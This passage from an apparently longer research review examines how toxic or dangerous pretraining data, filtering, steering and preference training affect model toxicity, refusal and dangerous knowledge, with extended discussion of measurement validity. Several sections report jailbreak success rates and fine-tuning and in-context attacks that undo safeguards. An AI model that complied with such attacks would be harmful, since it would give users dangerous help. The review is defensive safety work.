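| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the 10% model's ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was almost the same. The researchers picked the 10% mixture because it had the lowest steered toxicity, which slightly exaggerates its advantage, but the 20-point gap is too large for that to matter much.

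The comparison at medium and strong settings is less fair, because the same steering strength raised the 10% model's loss much more. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 10% model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The advantage is therefore mostly on ToxiGen, which also supplied the statements for the probes, and some of those statements may have reappeared among the prompts.

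The higher losses also fit the hypothesis poorly. If the 10% model had a cleaner direction for toxicity, steering should have damaged it less, but strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the same nominal strength may shift one model more than the other, but it does mean that the steering results don't directly support it.

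Strong steering may lower toxicity scores by making the text too incoherent to be insulting. Its loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity 84% higher than without steering. The score of 2.6 can't rule out this explanation. Weak steering raised perplexity by only about 3%, so general damage probably doesn't explain its result. However, the loss was measured on ordinary web text, and the damage could be worse when the model continues a statement about a minority.

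### A large gain from preference training, a small one from fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lower scores again mean less toxic output.

| Share of 4chan text | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
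| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The DPO results are better evidence than the steering results that adding toxic text helps. DPO does not use the ToxiGen probes, the gain appears on both sets of prompts, and the loss is nearly the same with clean data (2.71) as with 10% 4chan text (2.73). On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model's toxicity fell to 13.0 after DPO, while the clean model's fell only to 20.4 with medium steering, at about the same loss.

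After SFT, by contrast, the 10% model scored only about two points lower than the clean one on either set of prompts. With two training runs per mixture, that gap could easily be chance. The two methods may differ because SFT shows a model only answers to imitate, while DPO contrasts good answers with worse ones. A model that already distinguishes toxic from harmless text may learn more from that contrast, but nobody has tested this explanation.

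Whether adding toxic text helps therefore depends on the training that follows. It helps little if the developer relies on SFT, and if the developer publishes the pretrained model, users get a more toxic one. In a jailbreak test with strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Labelling toxic text during pretraining

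*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, a paper from Nvidia, also keeps toxic text in the corpus but labels it. The researchers scored samples of 2,000 tokens with Perspective. In one method, MEDA, they put "toxicity: 0.5" before most samples that scored at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those that scored below 0.1. In the other, INST, they instead used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." When using the trained model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

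Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST cut the probability of toxicity by 61% on average and MEDA by 54%. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones cut it by only 17%. The pattern held in a model with 8.3 billion parameters, where INST cut it by 69.5% and replacement by 19.6%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the label at the start of the prompt. The labels and the toxicity scores for the output both came from Perspective, so this evaluation is circular in a way the 4chan experiment is not.

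Li and colleagues used both methods as baselines. MEDA scored 22.0 on ToxiGen and 28.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 19.0 and 30.1, with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering did better on all three measures.

The MEDA comparison may not be fair, though. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as adding Perspective's exact score to each sentence. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* tested exact scores in its smallest model and found that they cut the probability of toxicity by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two fixed labels. INST doesn't use exact scores, so its result doesn't have this problem. But if Li and colleagues labelled only C4, which contains little abuse, the model would have had few toxic examples to learn from with either method.

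Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop labelling further in *Steerable by Design*, replacing the two labels with 844 features that describe the upcoming text. A separate part of the model reads these features during pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model can be steered more strongly than comparable open models can with prompting or activation steering. They also cite a benchmark in which activation steering did worse than simple prompting. Prompting may have done worse in the 4chan experiment because those models had not yet learned to follow instructions.

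### Three meanings of "toxic"

The 4chan experiment defines toxicity in three ways. In the training data, it means text from a particular 4chan board; for the probes, it means ToxiGen statements that people rated as toxic; and in the models' output, it means text with a high Perspective score. This variety is partly a strength, because the experiment used different measures to select the training text and to grade the results.

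Defining toxic text by the website it came from creates a different problem. Posts on 4chan differ from C4 in style, slang and subject as well as in abuse, and any of these differences could have made the model easier to detoxify. The experiment has no model trained on harmless 4chan text for comparison, although Wang and colleagues included a similar control for Reddit.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) suggests how researchers could create a similar control for 4chan. It used the language model Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of posts from the same 4chan dataset, which greatly lowered their Perspective scores. If a model trained on the rewritten posts were just as easy to detoxify as one trained on the originals, the abuse in the originals would not explain why they make detoxification easier.

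Identity terms may also affect the steering results. Li and colleagues trained more probes on Jigsaw's labelled comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and took the higher count as a sign of better understanding. But the clean model's list includes "Gay", and the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". If the directions used for steering are similar, steering could lower the toxicity score partly by making the model avoid naming these groups. Counting how often the model names a group before and after steering would test this.

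Perspective is weak at detecting polite prejudice, which could even reverse the ranking. A model trained on 4chan might well have learned crude abuse as the main sign of toxicity. Steering would then remove mostly crude abuse and leave the insinuations that Perspective misses. If the outputs still exist, rescoring them with a second classifier trained on ToxiGen, like the one in *IF-GUIDE*, could check this.

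The findings on recognition, probe accuracy, loss and general knowledge support the claim that exposure to 4chan helps a model recognise toxic text, and they do not involve Perspective. The claim that this makes a model easier to detoxify depends entirely on Perspective, whether the method is prompting, steering, SFT or DPO.

Human ratings would matter most for the lowest scores, because Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's high scores become unreliable after strong detoxification. Raters could also judge whether the steered text still makes sense.

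Measuring loss separately on African American English (AAE) would show whether steering makes the model worse at predicting the dialect. An average over web text can easily hide this damage. If 1% of the test text were in AAE and steering raised the loss on it by 1, making perplexity 2.7 times as high, the overall loss would rise by only 0.01. Adding 4chan posts also does not restore the AAE pages that C4's word list removed.

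### Does the toxic text improve general ability?

Li and colleagues report that a moderate amount of 4chan text improved general capability. On MMLU, models trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Whether the 1.6-point spread exceeds chance depends on the format of the test.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of their MMLU scores was 0.57 points when the models chose between lettered options, and 0.22 when the researchers instead checked which answer text the model gave the highest probability. With a standard deviation of 0.57, the highest and lowest scores among six equally capable models would differ by 1.6 points or more about a third of the time, but with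 0.22 this would almost never happen.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that models with up to a billion parameters do no better than guessing when they choose between lettered options. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, but the models in the 4chan experiment scored above 31%, which suggests that the experiment used the other, less noisy format. The improvement may therefore be real, unless smaller models vary more from run to run.

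Adding 4chan text didn't improve average accuracy on eight other benchmarks, which was 52% with no 4chan text, 51% with 10% and 52% with 20%. On one of them, BoolQ, accuracy fell from 58% with clean data to 50% with 10% 4chan text, but was 57% with 20%. Together, the benchmarks suggest that the 4chan text did little harm to general ability, but they don't give developers a reason to add it.

### Replies and related experiments

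Nobody appears to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment or repeated it with a larger model. Scale could change the result in either direction. A larger model has more dimensions, so rare concepts may overlap less to begin with. A larger corpus with the same share of toxic documents contains more of them in total, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the total matters. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 10% would be 1.5 trillion tokens of abuse, which developers would struggle to find.

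Most published replies discuss the claim without repeating the test. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which finds evidence for training on unfiltered web text, calls the claim counterintuitive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it holds for tendencies such as toxicity but not for precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing medical text made refusal training on medical questions work better.

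Wang and colleagues provide the closest independent evidence on how well models recognize toxicity. They added between 20 million and 320 million toxic Reddit tokens to a billion-token training run, and the model's recognition of toxicity consistently improved as the amount of toxic text increased. They did not test whether the added text also made steering or DPO more effective.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied how pretraining text affects later training. They trained six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B on a further 500 million tokens each, using a different source for each copy. One source combined harmful requests and unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions. After identical SFT, the copy trained on this source refused harmful requests no more often than the copy trained on ordinary web text. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by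 24.0 percentage points in the critique-trained copy and 32.2 in the web-trained copy. The critique text reduced the drop only when it came last in pretraining.

This supports the broader idea that what a model reads in pretraining can affect how it responds to alignment. But the unsafe drafts came with criticism, so the result doesn't show that raw abuse would help. Lu and colleagues also measured refusal instead of toxicity. The difference matters because DPO on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, made the 10% model in the 4chan experiment less toxic but made every copy here more willing to answer harmful requests.

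*IF-GUIDE* takes the opposite approach, penalising a model during pretraining for predicting toxic tokens. By Detoxify's scores, Pythia-1B's expected maximum toxicity was 0.097 with this penalty and DPO, compared with 0.437 with DPO alone, though perplexity rose from 19.1 to 22.6. The penalised model still seems to have learned what toxicity is. Reversing its internal toxicity direction made its output much more toxic, which suggests that the model was using the direction to suppress abuse. This fits the idea that exposure to toxic text is useful, but neither this model nor those that Wang and colleagues trained to read toxic sentences without predicting them were trained to write abuse. Neither study compares its method with adding ordinary 4chan text and then applying DPO, so it's unclear which approach gives the least toxic model for the same loss in quality.

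## Do the conclusions hold when harm means dangerous help or knowledge?

The conclusions hold only in part. A model can be polite while explaining how to commit fraud, so a low toxicity score is weak evidence that it is safe in other ways. In small models, filtering training data has worked well at keeping out specialist knowledge. It has done much less to stop models from complying with harmful requests, and in one experiment a model trained on only the safest text complied slightly more often.

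### Wording, willingness and knowledge

A developer may use "harm" to mean a model's offensive wording, its tendency to help with harmful requests, or its dangerous knowledge. The table compares three possible answers to a user who asks how to break into someone else's email account.

| Answer | Offensive wording | Willing to help | Knows how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user and refuses | Yes | No | Unclear |
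| Politely gives instructions that work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Politely gives instructions that don't work | No | Yes | No |

A toxicity classifier would flag only the first answer, which is no use to a criminal.

Some tests combine willingness and knowledge in one number. If *w* is the chance that a model tries to help and *k* is the chance that its attempt would work, the chance of a harmful answer is

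$$h = w\,k$$

Suppose filtering out technical text lowers *k* from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.3, because the model has seen fewer examples of harmful requests. Working answers fall from 10% to 3%, while attempts rise from 20% to 30%. The filtered mixture would look safer to a researcher who counts working answers but more dangerous to one who counts attempts.

The politeness of a model's wording can change independently of its dangerous knowledge and its willingness to give dangerous help. Textbooks contain much more chemistry and much less abuse than hostile forum posts, so a developer who replaces the posts with textbooks should expect a politer model that knows more about dangerous substances.

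Developers can also address these harms at different stages of training. Reflection filtered Beam's pretraining data, then later trained a separate copy of the model on its safety principles and used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model. Reflection postponed pretraining filters for individual harms until future models.

### Why the safest text did not give the safest model

The main experiment on willingness is in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus that included educational web pages, programming questions and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, which the researchers describe as five levels although the scale has six values. They then scored the rest of the text with two cheaper measures, the language model Qwen 2.5-7B and a small classifier,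 and gave each document the higher of the two scores.

They used the unsafe documents in four ways:

- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 so that they explained the sensitive subject. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- **Refusal data.** Documents scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons.
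- **Moral education.** A language model turned those dialogues into articles like the ones on educational websites.
- **Harm tags.** The researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. A model trained this way can avoid unsafe text as it writes, by dropping the half of its candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to the marker.

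The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They first trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems before testing it, because even harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the row above.

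| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rephrased documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal data | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that strict filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. But the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest. With 1,000 test requests, it would be a little over twice its standard error, which doesn't include differences between training runs.

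Taking the higher of two scores catches more unsafe text, but it also marks more harmless text as unsafe. The model trained on the safest documents was therefore not trained on some harmless writing about sensitive subjects, and that loss may have worsened its results more than the lack of unsafe text did. The rephrased documents put those subjects back in a harmless form and lowered the rate by 10.2 points, which fits either explanation.

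The figures also don't support the paper's statement that moral education brought the largest gain. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than rephrasing or refusal data (8.5 points). The tags lowered it by about 12 points, but they had to be in the pretraining data to work this well. When the researchers used them only in later instruction training, the rate was about 30%.

The measured benefit of the changed pretraining data depends on when researchers tested the models. Straight after pretraining, the standard model complied with 44% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 11%. After instruction training, the models looked similar, and the gap reopened only after further training on mathematics problems. A developer who tested the models only after instruction training would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. Maini and colleagues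 call the rates at that point near zero, but they also report that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training. If it reached 38.8%, it must have started at around 10%.

The changes had little effect on general ability, with average scores on nine benchmarks ranging from 42.7% to 43.5%. The researchers also tested whether the models wrongly refused 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. They found no overall increase in these refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest one.

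### Keeping knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* examined knowledge instead of willingness. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with public questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8% to 9% of the corpus. A milder version applied the same rule to the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, a classifier reviewed the documents the list flagged and removed only about half of them. The table's second column gives the models' accuracy when they are given all four answers together. The third gives their accuracy when they rate each answer separately, which makes guessing harder.

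| Training data | Filtered subject, answers together | Filtered subject, answers separate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models rated the answers separately, their scores were close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so they could hardly fall further. The models' general ability hardly changed.

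The knowledge was also hard to restore, even when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but they expect finding enough good training text to be harder.

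Filtering did not stop the models from using such knowledge when someone supplied it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the test included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented models from using the supplied passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

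A second experiment supports these results with a different subject and a finer filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical knowledge but keep biology. Medicine, like the earlier subject, stood in for something dangerous. For the same loss of medical ability, removing only the medical tokens did less damage to biology than removing whole documents.

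On medical text, the largest model trained with medical tokens removed had the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one 30th of the computation. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and gave far worse answers to ordinary health questions. One answered a user instead of refusing, but lacked the knowledge to answer correctly and said that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

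The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

They also trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A test with only health questions would not have revealed this failure.

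Even with the better filter, the models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease, though they could tell medicine from other subjects. A developer who removed both fields from the training data could train the model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to train it to refuse questions about only one of them.

### Does filtering suppress knowledge better than tendencies?

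O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their results seemed to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, and with the experiment in which adding 4chan posts made models easier to detoxify. They propose that the difference comes from what the filter targets. Precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without that part can't supply them. A model can easily pick up or return to a tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, because this doesn't require precise knowledge.

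Filtering does affect tendencies. In earlier experiments, models trained on filtered text wrote less toxic text in ordinary use. The proposal is about whether that effect lasts when someone tries to undo it.

To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. In one attack they fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, and in another they put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. GPT-4o graded the responses to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and considerably more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models.

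The hypothesis predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for it. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in the biology experiment, and the two experiments also used different filters, training and attacks. Any of these differences could explain why the effects of one kind of filtering lasted and those of the other did not. GPT-4o's grades also combined two things the hypothesis separates, whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded, so a filtered model that tried more often but gave worse answers could get the same grade as an unfiltered one.

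The claim about knowledge is therefore fairly well supported for small models, since two teams reached it with different subjects and filters. The claim that filtering gives little lasting protection against harmful tendencies rests on very few models, and the explanation for the difference is still a hypothesis, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. To test it directly, researchers could filter the same corpus separately for a subject and for a tendency, train a model on each version, and attack both models in the same way.

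The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The report summarises existing research and adds no new evidence. Because its comparison varies both breadth and kind, it leaves unclear how well filtering would work on a narrow piece of knowledge or a broad tendency.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing a skill

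In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. On the company's own hacking test, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that the version trained with it showed.

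In each task, the model must turn a recently disclosed software flaw into a working attack, and it gets three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance per attempt would have fallen by a fifth, from about 54% to 43%, while the reported score fell by only a tenth. Tasks vary in difficulty, so these per-attempt figures are rough.

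The modest effect doesn't contradict the biology and medicine results. According to Maier, Moonshot removed the material from the later stages of training and kept general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which could already carry out some attacks. Finding and exploiting a flaw also draws on many of the same abilities as ordinary programming. Hacking therefore differs from both a set of rare facts and a mere tendency, and a developer who wants a model that programs well can't filter out everything hacking depends on.

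The results of even a direct test of skill depend heavily on the choice of tasks. British and American government institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as measuring whether a model can develop a complete attack from a given flaw. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. In 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing. Moonshot's test requires a model to do this, and K3 passed a third of it, probably because the target software and the help provided were different. The institutes reported separately that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so their assessment distinguishes willingness from skill.

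### Familiar measurement errors

Toxicity classifiers often mistake a mention of a group for an attack on it, and safety graders can similarly mistake a mention of a dangerous subject for harmful content. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1-8B as a grader, it scored an article about a student's automatic sunglasses 4, citing self-harm and radiation. They chose a different model, but they take the higher of two graders' scores, so an error by either grader can get a harmless page flagged. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages and their errors are unrelated, together they flag almost 10%. The small classifier's training examples also included toxic comments from Jigsaw's data and statements from ToxiGen, so it may have inherited errors from both.

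In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, guardrail models also flagged political text that one annotator wanted to keep because removing it would lose a point of view.

How much this confusion matters depends on whether the target is knowledge or willingness. A filter meant to remove medical knowledge should select text by subject, so it can rightly flag a sentence for being about catheters. Subject is a poor guide to willingness, because a scam, a police warning about it and a refusal to write one all have the same subject. Even for knowledge, Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text related to a subject, which isn't always the text that gives a model the ability.

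Word lists are also imprecise for this kind of harm. The list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, compared with about a third of the whole set. So it may suit a developer who would rather lose harmless biology documents than miss relevant ones.

On some tests, a model can also answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original biology questions. For 32% of the questions, three language models could all pick the right answer from the options alone. The strictly filtered model still scored 49% on those questions, so keeping them would have made the filter look less effective than it was. The researchers dropped them from their main multiple-choice test.

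Circular evaluation is a problem here too. The word list came from a collection of scientific papers, some of which were also used to write the test questions. A low score therefore shows that the filter removed what the questions cover, but other dangerous knowledge could remain. In the medical experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 helped label the text that trained the filter, helped select the medical text for measuring loss, and graded the health answers. If it classifies too little as medical, the filter and those tests will miss the same material. The exam questions are a better check because they come from real medical exams.

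## What would a robust measurement of toxicity need?

A robust measurement needs a stated definition of toxicity and evidence that the instrument measures it. It also needs human labels for each model's outputs, because a classifier's errors can differ between models. These labels are the expensive part: if two models have true toxicity rates of 4% and 3%, estimating the gap to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,600 to 2,600 labelled outputs per model, depending on the method.

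### Stating a definition and testing the instrument

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend that computer scientists adopt the same methods. They want researchers to define the abstract idea they are measuring, state the assumptions that connect it to their instrument, and test those assumptions before using the results.

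In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) work through the example of text that demeans social groups, a concept close to toxicity. They break it down into patterns that a reader can recognise and count, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. This requires no software, so members of those groups can dispute the definition before anyone builds a classifier. They might object that the list leaves out slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational".

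A toxicity measure has content validity if it covers everything in the definition of toxicity and nothing else. A classifier that scores only the first 501 characters lacks content validity when the definition concerns whole documents. A word list also lacks it when the definition includes polite claims that a group is inferior.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the other measures. Two programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend may agree because both treat arrests as a record of crimes. Similarly, Perspective and Detoxify agree partly because both were trained on labels that Jigsaw collected. Disagreement can mislead too. Llama Guard's poor agreement with other guardrail models is weak evidence of how well it detects abuse, because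 its policy also covers unrelated harms.

A toxicity measure should also ignore things that merely accompany toxicity, a property known as discriminant validity. For example, a harmless text's score shouldn't depend on whether the writer uses African American English (AAE) or mentions gay people. In their audit, Stranisci and colleagues looked at sentences that none of four pretraining filters had flagged. Of those that the guardrail model Qwen3Guard marked unsafe, 22.8% fell under "politically sensitive" topics. A researcher who reported Qwen3Guard's overall unsafe rate as toxicity would partly be measuring how often a model discusses politics.

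Predictive validity is the extent to which toxicity scores predict events outside the text. Jigsaw's definition implies that people leave a discussion after a toxic comment. Researchers can check whether they do, and the evidence is mixed. For a language model, a more useful test might be whether the scores predict which outputs users complain about.

A toxicity measure validated for one purpose may not be valid for another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier that works well on website comments may therefore work badly on speeches, novels or other documents in a training corpus.

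### Comparing two data mixtures

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a Perspective filter makes a model less toxic. The developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the same corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random, so that the two differ only in which text is missing. Several training runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. The measurement could then proceed as follows:

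1. Name the harm, for example "insults and demeaning claims about people, whether crude or polite", and decide in advance whether reclaimed slurs count.
2. Grade the models' outputs with a measure that played no part in filtering the data.
3. Add measures trained on different labels. If one classifier learned from Jigsaw's comments, another could be trained on ToxiGen.
4. Have people label a random sample of each model's outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Report the results separately by dialect and by whether the text mentions a social group.
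5. Measure each model's loss on text by and about minorities, and don't use a toxicity classifier to select that text.
6. Publish the versions, thresholds, prompts and rating instructions, and describe who the raters were.
7. Show the comparison under every reasonable combination of these choices.

Researchers must draw the sample for human labelling at random, or at least with known probabilities so that they can reweight it. If people label only the outputs that a classifier flags, they will find its false positives but none of the abuse it misses. The raters should include people who speak the dialects that appear in the sample.

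A developer who reports every combination of measurement choices should look at which ones disagree, rather than only counting how many favour each model. With three classifiers, three thresholds, two sets of prompts and two ways of summarising the scores, there are 36 comparisons. Suppose the filtered model looks less toxic in the 24 that use classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels, and more toxic in the 12 that use one trained on ToxiGen. The most likely explanation is that the filter reduced crude abuse but not polite prejudice, which a count of 24 to 12 would hide. The developer should also choose the combinations before seeing any results, to avoid dropping inconvenient ones later.

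### Correcting a measured rate

Human labels also allow a researcher to correct a classifier's measured toxicity rate. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, model A measured 5.1% and model B 7.3%, although B was less toxic. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate *m* gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For model A, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, the corrected rate is (0.0512 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 4%. For model B, with a false positive rate of 5%, it is (0.0725 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 3%, so the correction restores the right order. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with the error rates estimated from human labels.

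Each model needs its own error rates. If a researcher applied model A's rates to model B, the formula would give 6.7% instead of 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this mistake and warns that it can become severe when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by that difference.

Estimating a false positive rate accurately takes many labels. To get within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the number of non-toxic texts needed is

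$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times \text{FPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{d^2}$$

Estimating a false positive rate of 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 1,800 texts per group. Two models, two dialects, and texts with and without a mention of a social group make eight groups, or about 14,600 texts. With three raters per text and 20 seconds per judgement, rating them would take about 240 hours.

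Even this would not reliably rank models A and B. If the researcher estimated B's false positive rate as 4% instead of 5%, B's corrected toxicity rate would be 4.3%, higher than A's. Some studies rely on far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. It based its false positive rate on 94 pairs of comments, three of which were misclassified. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 9%. That much uncertainty might be acceptable where similar comments are common, but it would be too much for measuring a toxicity rate of 3%.

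The same paper sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the measured rate is below the classifier's false positive rate. A heavily detoxified model could easily fall into that range. A reported rate of zero would then mean only that the classifier flagged no more text than expected from false positives alone.

When toxicity is rare, counting the toxic texts in a human-labelled sample can require fewer texts than correcting the classifier's errors. To estimate the gap between A and B to within one point, counting takes about 2,600 outputs per model, while the correction needs about 4,200 non-toxic texts per model, even if the researcher knows everything except the false positive rates. The error rates are still worth estimating for each group, because they show whose text the classifier misjudges.

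### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a more economical approach that combines a small labelled sample with a large number of automatic scores. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, the estimate can be written as

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{L} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{U} - \bar{f}_{L})$$

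Here *ȳ*<sub>L</sub> is the share of the labelled outputs that people call toxic, *f̄*<sub>L</sub> is the share of those outputs that the classifier flags, and *f̄*<sub>U</sub> is the share it flags in a large unlabelled sample. The weight *λ* determines how much the estimate relies on the classifier.

Suppose people label 2,000 of model B's outputs and call 3.3% of them toxic. The classifier flags 7.5% of these outputs but only 7.25% of 100,000 unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too much toxic text by chance. The method multiplies this 0.25-point difference by a weight of 0.32 and subtracts the result from 3.3%. This gives an estimate of 3.22%, which is closer to the true rate of 3%. The classifier's false positives don't bias the estimate, because on average they raise both of its rates equally and cancel out.

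The original method gives the classifier full weight (*λ* = 1). For model B, that would require about 80% more labels than human labelling alone, because the classifier's many false positives add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing the weight from the data, so a poor classifier counts for less.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a classifier that explains half the variation in human labels roughly halves the number of labels needed. In this example, the classifier explains 48% of the variation for model A but only 24% for model B, whose harmless text it misjudges more often. With the best weights and plenty of unlabelled outputs, comparing the models would take about 1,600 labels per model instead of 2,600. The savings are smaller for kinds of text that the classifier judges less accurately, which often include minority dialects.

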